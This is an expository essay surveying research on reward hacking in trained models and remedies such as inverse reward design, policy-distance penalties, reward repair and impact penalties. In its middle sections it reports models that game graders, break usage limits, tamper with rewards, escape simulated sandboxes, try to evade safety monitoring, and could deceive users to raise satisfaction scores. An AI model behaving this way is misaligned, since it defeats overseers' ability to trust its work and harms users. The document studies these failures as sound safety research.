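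It may seem strange that permission should make a model behave better. One explanation is that a model's training text links cheating with bad character, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. Think of somebody trying to guess an assistant's character from its conduct. Suppose 1% of assistants are ill-intentioned and cheat 90% of the time, while the rest cheat 2% of the time when the rules forbid it. After seeing one cheat, the observer should put the chance of bad intentions at

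$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.02}\approx 31\%.$$

If the rules allow the exploit and well-intentioned assistants use it just as often, the chance stays at 1%. Training doesn't do this calculation, but it may have a similar result if it strengthens whatever character the model associates with its own behaviour.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model that learns to reward hack also takes on traits it associates with reward hackers. They trained a model on synthetic documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't make. After the model learned to exploit programming tasks, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Training on the documents alone or the exploits alone had little effect.

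They also replicated the benefit of permission. Models that exploited the tasks with permission scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that never learned to exploit them. But the permission had to be in the prompt. When the researchers instead trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults, it defended this view even in debate. It then became more misaligned than a model without the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated view of reward hacking poorly predicted how reward hacking would affect it.

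The AI Security Institute didn't find a clear benefit from inoculation. With the smallest OLMo model, the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests came from runs with permissive prompts. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because Golechha and colleagues ran each wording only once and there was little misalignment to reduce, but it does show that inoculation doesn't always help.

Permission can also leave the misalignment tied to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do exactly that. When they later repeated the instruction and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Under a prompt with the opposite meaning, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. (These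 were imitation experiments too, though training on a model's own answers brings them closer to reinforcement learning.)

Giving the model permission to use the exploit reduces the damage to the rest of its behaviour, but it does not fix the reward. The checker still rewards the exploit and the model still uses it, so the programs it writes are as useless as before.

### Eighty faulty environments

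In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own flawed environments. Each environment consisted of a kind of task and its grader. Models had exploited some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that others were open to exploitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises the experiment.

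The tests included simulations based partly on the attack on Hugging Face. A second language model generated the result of every action, so no action could reach a real system. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It was willing to tamper with its reward function and to give advice on biological weapons if this would satisfy a grader. In one task, it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

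Qi and colleagues ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved as much as the trained model. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative, because the public models differ from the trained model in many other ways. Anthropic's summary describes the behaviour but gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

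Anthropic concludes that extensive reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. It also believes that its work on repairing environments is a major reason its public models behave better. The experiment supports the first claim more directly. Testing the second would require training a model on Anthropic's usual mixture of tasks with the faults left in. The experiment used 80 environments chosen because they were faulty, so faults were much more concentrated than in the usual mixture. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in that mixture, and some of those were merely broken.

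The bad behaviour was limited in a way that the earlier experiments gave no reason to expect. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model was no worse than an ordinary Opus model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and to escape to the internet when somebody tried to persuade it. But it would do such things if the prompt announced a grade and a grader was clearly visible.

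### Why the spread differs

At the imaginary school, the model trained by Qi and colleagues would alter the exam marks but otherwise treat the pupils well. The model trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues might also sabotage the school's safety inspection. Both models learned from flawed rewards on real Anthropic tasks, but the experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell from a direct comparison why the models behave differently.

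How far the effects of learning to cheat spread may depend on the starting model. A pretrained model has no settled character as an assistant, so learning to cheat may shape all of it, while a model already trained to be helpful and honest may keep the new behaviour separate. Khursheed and colleagues found some support for this when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow written principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for exploiting programming tasks.

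In the model without the principles, this second stage raised the rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming problems from 3% to 38%. The models with principles also learned to cheat on programming, but they gamed the grading less often than the model without principles on the thank-you notes and similar tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. Earlier character training therefore didn't prevent the cheating that the reward directly encouraged, but it seemed to limit its spread to other kinds of tasks.

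This explanation can't be complete, because GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B were already finished assistants when researchers taught them to cheat, and both became misaligned in ways unrelated to their training tasks.

Synthetic documents may also have caused part of the broad misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of their four models more misaligned. A preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can make a model more or less likely to do it. But Jose and Stastny also saw misalignment spread in models that hadn't been trained on such documents, so the documents aren't necessary for it.

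A model can learn to exploit a flawed reward even when only a minority of its training tasks contain the flaw. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a mix of tasks, a quarter of which had instructions that conflicted with the reward. The instructions limited how much the model could use an outside service, but the reward counted only completed work, and the model could complete more by breaking the limit. After 128 updates, it broke the limit to complete more work in 97.9% of attempts at these tasks.

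Sound tasks may therefore fail to stop a model from learning an exploit and instead teach it when to use the exploit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment. It looks much like what Qi and colleagues found, except that the cue there was a visible grader instead of fish. A model trained on friendly conversations without a score and faulty tasks with one could learn to tell the two situations apart.

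Astral Codex Ten offers another explanation, that the model may see hacking a grader as serving a good cause, namely getting through its training. It compares this with an experiment in which a model trained on requests for insecure code for a class appeared to stay aligned. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained in this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned teaching materials. A harmless reason may therefore confine the misalignment to certain contexts instead of preventing it, which would fit the behaviour of the model trained by Qi and colleagues. Nobody has shown that this model thought of its hacking as serving a good cause.

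The same blog reports a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that quick habits, such as a clickbait style, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but plans with many steps don't. He bases this on his everyday work with models that cheat on benchmarks but have never tried anything similar with him. The sabotage in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment counts against the theory, unless the model treated the request to write a detector as another graded task.

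Differences between the tests probably explain some of the disagreement as well. The AI Security Institute replaced the original judges because they had marked gibberish and confusion as misalignment. It also found that telling one misaligned model about an evaluation made it behave *better*, whereas a visible grader made the model trained by Qi and colleagues behave worse. These results are compatible if the first model expected a test of its conduct and the second expected a score for finishing the task. (The institute tried this on only two models and isn't confident in the effect.)

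Resemblance to the training situation has the best support of these explanations, because Dubiński and colleagues changed only the wording of a question and the misalignment appeared. Controlled comparisons also support the effect of permission, though one replication did not clearly show it. The evidence on the starting model is mixed. Finding out why the two Anthropic experiments differ would require training a pretrained model and a finished assistant on the same faulty environments and giving both the same tests.

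An agent that behaves badly only when it sees that its work is graded is less worrying than one that has become malicious in general. But it could still behave badly in many workplaces, because much ordinary work comes with a visible score, such as a test suite, a sales target or a customer rating.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong goal

The earlier test distinguishes outer from inner misalignment by applying the reward function to the bad behaviour. Fooling a programming check scores highly, so this is outer misalignment. Framing a colleague would earn no reward from the same check, so the fault lies in what the model learned, which is inner misalignment in Shah's broad sense.

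Here the model learned a wrong goal from a wrong reward, whereas the agent in the red-tag example learned a wrong goal even though its reward was correct. A developer who assigns wrong rewards and wrong goals to different teams could easily miss the connection, because evidence of a faulty programming task may turn up in a conversation unrelated to programming.

The graded-task pattern is harder to classify. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. Such a model may pursue the base objective faithfully during training. It would then have no inner misalignment, and the fault would lie entirely in the reward. After release there is no training reward, but the model may keep trying to satisfy some grader. Reward could become a model's target in this way, though Turner thinks people assume too readily that it will.

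OpenAI's definition does not specify whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Models of both kinds could behave the same way in every experiment described here, but only the first kind would keep seeking approval if it were no longer useful for anything else.

Anthropic saw a mild version of this carry-over while training Claude Mythos Preview. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies even when the prompt hadn't mentioned one. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Correcting the rewards would have removed the incentive but not necessarily the habit, so Anthropic changed the environments and discarded three days of training to return to a version of the model that hadn't yet learned it.

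## Tests of proposed remedies

Anthropic could undo the unwanted habit because it had noticed the problem and still had an earlier version of the model. Researchers have also looked for ways to limit the damage from a flawed reward before anyone has found the flaw. Adding rules to the goal doesn't do this, because designers have to foresee each bad policy. Giving a model permission to use an exploit doesn't do it either, because the reward stays the same.

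### Treating the reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the goal instead of a definition of it. Designers usually have some environment in mind and choose a reward that works there. An agent that knows which environment it was can work out which goals would have made that reward a sensible choice. Let $\tilde w$ be the written reward, $w$ a candidate for the true one, and $\tilde\phi$ a list of features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the original environment. The model assumes that

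$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right),$$

so a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true goal. The number $\beta$ sets how competent the agent takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

Suppose the designer of the cancer reward tested it in the version of the town where the agent could only do nothing or develop a cure, and could have written either −1 or +1 per recorded cancer death. The agent starts with equal probabilities on three possible goals: few recorded cancer deaths, few deaths of any kind, and many recorded cancer deaths. With $\beta = 1$, the first two goals end up at almost exactly 50% each, and the third at less than one in a million. The designer's choice of reward can't distinguish between the first two, because developing the cure is the better of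 the two available actions under both.

The agent now moves to the full town, where it can also kill people and forge certificates. These are the gains over doing nothing under each of the two remaining goals:

| Policy | Only recorded cancer deaths matter | All deaths matter | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Develop a cure | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Kill everyone at once | 25 | −900 | −900 |
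| Falsify the death certificates | 25 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that picks the policy with the best worst case develops the cure. It rejects the massacre, even though the designer never thought of one, because nothing in the original test showed that other deaths don't matter. An agent that averaged over the goals would be less safe. If it gave the first goal more than about 58% of the weight, it would forge certificates, because forgery would then have the highest average gain.

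Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava covered 5% of the test maps, and the written reward did not account for it. Robots that used the method and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

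The method also makes an agent avoid good surprises. The robot would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. In the town, if the best vaccine relied on a gene therapy that was not in the original test, some candidate goal would penalise gene therapy heavily, so the agent would reject the vaccine.

A poor set of candidate goals causes the opposite problem. If none of them counts deaths from other causes, killing everyone scores very well even in the worst case. The agent doesn't need to know the true goal in advance, but someone has to give it a list that includes a goal close to the true one. A very broad list can stop the agent from acting. With $\beta = 0.2$, the goal of *more* cancer deaths keeps a probability of about 2.4%, and an agent that plans for the worst of fifty randomly sampled goals has about a 70% chance of including it. If that goal is included, the cure looks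 harmful and the agent does nothing.

Two follow-up methods require more input from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the agent ask which of several reward functions the designer prefers, choosing the questions it expects to be most informative. They report that this does substantially better than the original method in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them. For the town, the designer might write one reward for the hospital and another for the office that issues death certificates, and would be more likely to think of accuracy when writing the second.

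Russell, who worked on inverse reward design, proposes more broadly in *Human Compatible* that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of saving 20 lives and a 10% chance of killing 50 people. Carrying it out saves a net 13 lives on average, but first asking someone who can recognise the bad case and stop the plan raises the average to 18. Asking no longer helps if that person judges wrongly more than about 22% of the time. A machine that has become certain of people's preferences also has no reason to ask, even if it is wrong about them.

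*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses uncertainty more simply, by reducing the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. It reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. The method wouldn't help if everyone made the same mistake. For example, three annotators who saw only the town's register would all give the forged decade the highest rating.

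### Staying close to accepted practice

A hospital may not know what its reward leaves out but still regard its current practice as acceptable. The bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved in *Correlated Proxies* limits the harm a policy can do if it stays close to such a reference policy. To use the bound in training, they have the agent maximise

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

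The symbols mean the same as in the bound, so $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. A weaker correlation $r$ calls for a larger penalty.

Here are some invented figures for a hospital whose agent receives −1 per recorded cancer death:

| Action | Share of patients now | Recorded cancer deaths per 100 | Survivors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 90% | 50 | 50 |
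| Better drug | 9.9% | 30 | 70 |
| Usual care, false certificate | 0.1% | 0 | 50 |
| Kill the patient by other means | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Untried cure | 0% | 10 | 90 |

Without a penalty, killing and forgery tie for first place. To calculate $\chi^2$, we divide by each action's current share, which is zero for killing, so killing even one patient in a thousand makes the penalty infinite. The formula measures only how unusual an action is, so it also rules out the untried cure, whose share is zero too, even though the cure would save more patients than anything else in the table.

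Forgery is a harder case because it already happens occasionally. With these figures, $r$ is about 0.97, and the policy with the highest penalised reward gives 92% of patients the better drug and forges certificates for the other 8%. Survival rises from 52 to 68 patients in 100, as the bound guarantees, but forgery becomes eighty times as common.

The penalty covers the states an agent reaches as well as its choices in each state, because small differences in choices can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step eventually produced blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement. Nobody can calculate exactly how the states the two policies visit differ in a large task, so they train a second network to tell those states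 apart and estimate the penalty from its output.

They tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy reward also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. These are the median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands (higher is better):

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Insulin | Tomatoes |
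|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented the collapse in every task. In traffic and insulin, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but in the COVID task it achieved only 11%. Avoiding harm and finding a much better policy are different achievements, and the bound guarantees only the first. (The tomato agent beat the one trained on the true reward, which must therefore have fallen short of the optimum.)

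These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer with a real task can't see the true reward and would have to guess which strength to use.

Liu, Sun and Zheng replace the single proxy with every reward that has a given correlation with it under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $z$ is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, this amounts to maximising

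$$r\,z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}.$$

In the hospital example, the share of forged certificates falls from 8% to about 2.5%. Killing is still ruled out because at least one reward in the set assigns it an enormous penalty, and the hospital's records are consistent with that reward. The records are also consistent with an enormous penalty for the untried cure.

In their tests, which used the same simulations, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier penalty, which is unsurprising because they were trained for that. They also remained competitive on the true reward. More usefully, the tests showed that the earlier method's agents sometimes entered states that the reference policy never visits, where the penalty should have been infinite. The network estimating the penalty had received too little training, and more training reduced the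 problem. In practice, the penalty therefore rules out mass killing less reliably than it does in theory.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also had to choose a correlation without knowing the true reward. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

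### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Instead of restraining an agent with a bad reward, people can correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of outcomes, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and ask which is better.
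3. Adjust $g$ so that the corrected returns predict the answers.
4. Train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat.

In a simulation of the town, the first policy might kill everyone, for a return of 0, while the reference policy does nothing and gets −25. The person prefers the reference policy's outcome. To predict that preference with 90% confidence under the usual model of preferences, the correction has to lower the massacre's return to −27.2, 2.2 points below doing nothing. The next policy forges certificates, and the person rejects that too. The third policy develops the cure, which the original reward already ranks above doing nothing, so two corrections are enough to put the cure first.

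Raising the return for the ordinary decade from −25 to 2.2 would also fit the first answer, but doing nothing would then score higher than the cure's −10. To avoid this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms that discourage changes to outcomes the person preferred and to pairs the original reward ranked correctly. Corrections therefore mostly lower the scores of bad behaviour. When they removed these terms, training became less stable and the corrected rewards favoured poor actions taken by the reference policy, as in the example.

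They prove two guarantees. The first covers a version of the method with an extra exploration step. If returns are a weighted sum of known features and answers follow the usual model of preferences, this version's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly doubles the total shortfall and halves the average per round. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, which left out the extra step.

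The second guarantee does apply to the version without that step. If a round of corrections leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, this is because people have already compared the two, and if they had preferred the reference, the corrected reward would have to match that preference and further training would have changed the policy. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, compare every relevant pair, and judge each outcome by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Even then, if the reference policy is to do nothing about cancer, the trained policy is guaranteed only to be at least as good as doing nothing.

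By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in the traffic, COVID, insulin and tomato simulations. In all but traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative at some stage. It also beat the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered the reference policies in that comparison too weak for those penalties to work well.

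A program, rather than people, produced the answers from the true reward, with some random error. Each comparison covered two complete runs, and a run in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, far more than a doctor could easily take in. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the repaired insulin reward, performance eventually got worse, so agents could still exploit that reward. Performance did not decline in this way with the repaired traffic and COVID rewards.

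The method is limited by what people can see. If the person in the town checks the register but not the bodies or the medical notes, the forged decade looks better than the ordinary one. That preference agrees with the original reward, so the method will not correct the flaw.

### Limiting side effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals such as "cure this person's cancer", which a powerful system could achieve by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. They don't try to list everything the system must not do. Instead, the system maximises

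$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures the system's impact on the world, and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that no success can justify an unlimited impact.

The system measures its impact by comparing how the world is likely to turn out with how it would have turned out if nobody had switched the system on. The comparison could use billions of unrelated variables that nobody needs to care about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that taking over the world would inevitably disturb many of these variables, while curing one patient could leave nearly all of them unchanged.

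This deals with the launch of nuclear missiles better than it deals with the patient. Suppose that she has a 90% chance of dying within a year without the system, and that $R$ is the size of the change in that chance. A cure that lowers it to 5% has an impact of 0.85, while killing her has an impact of only 0.1 because her death is closer to what would have happened anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to exempt intended effects from an impact penalty. For example, a system designed to cure a patient's cancer could compare only worlds in which her doctors later announce that she has recovered. She had some chance of recovering without the system, so a cure would then count as low impact. But the penalty wouldn't deter the system from killing her, so the designers still have to define success as a living, healthy patient rather than an absence of cancer cells. The penalty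 still protects other people if that definition has gaps.

The right value of $\mu$ is also hard to find. One could start with $\mu$ so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Suppose a cure gives $u = 0.6$, and a drastic plan gives $u = 1$ with an impact of 1. If the cure's impact is 0.3, the system chooses the cure for any $\mu$ between about 0.57 and 2. If the cure's impact is 0.7, the system does nothing until $\mu$ falls to 1, then goes straight to the drastic plan. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this danger themselves, and add that some tasks may have no safe setting.

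They report no experiments. They also warn that a series of low-impact systems might have a large combined effect, and that a system able to modify itself might change how it estimates its own impact.

### Letting the user steer

David Silver and Richard Sutton put more weight on correcting the reward during use. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents should learn from measured results in the world instead of relying mainly on human judgements of their answers. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A neural network would choose and combine these signals, and the user's reports of satisfaction would be used to adjust the network over time.

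For cancer, the signals might include smoking, weight and screening results. If the agent improved the results by persuading the user to skip any test likely to find a tumour, the user could object, and the network would learn to penalise missed tests. Silver and Sutton expect such corrections to catch many misaligned rewards before they do serious harm, but they don't claim that alignment would be perfect.

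Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proposal has an unsolved technical alignment problem. A capable agent could raise the user's satisfaction by deceiving or pressuring the user. Correction works if the user notices the missed tests and is free to complain, but fails if the agent has convinced the user that screening is pointless, which would improve both the test results and the satisfaction score. The flattering update to GPT-4o was a mild example of this problem.

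Silver and Sutton's essay proposes this reward scheme but does not test it. The scheme has an advantage over a fixed reward when people can see and reverse a mistake, such as an exercise plan that leaves someone exhausted, but complaints would come too late to prevent the massacre in the town.

### What people have to supply

Each remedy replaces the demand for a perfect reward with a demand for something else:

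| Remedy | What people supply besides a reward | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The original environment and a set of possible goals | Small grid worlds |
| Penalty for leaving accepted practice | An acceptable policy and an estimate of the correlation | Simulations and language models |
| Reward repair | A reference policy and repeated comparisons | Simulations with artificial answers |
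| Low impact | Variables to monitor, exemptions and a value for $\mu$ | No experiments |
| User-steered reward | Measured signals and continuing feedback | No experiments |

A penalty for departing from accepted practice may be the easiest of these remedies to introduce in hospitals, because they already have records of that practice. It is least useful for tasks that nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. Comparisons can reward a new treatment that works, but only if somebody can tell that it works.

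Laidlaw and colleagues tested their $\chi^2$ penalty on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The model's true reward was 16.37 before this training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 after training with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for $\chi^2$), though the $\chi^2$ penalty's smaller variation is itself an advantage.

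The $\chi^2$ penalty restrains a language model more strongly than the KL penalty because it grows much faster as an answer becomes more common. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence and about 1,000 to $\chi^2$. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, a penalty on choices is the same as a penalty on visits. The two would differ for an agent that takes many steps, but the experiment didn't include one.

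Liu, Sun and Zheng also tested their worst-case method on language models, using a proxy with 70 million parameters and a true reward model with 8 billion. The method had a better worst-case return than an ensemble of several reward models, which improved only slightly on the reference policy. In both experiments, the true reward was another network, not human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the usual comparison with a model trained directly on the true reward because they found that, with enough optimisation, a language model could hack that reward too.
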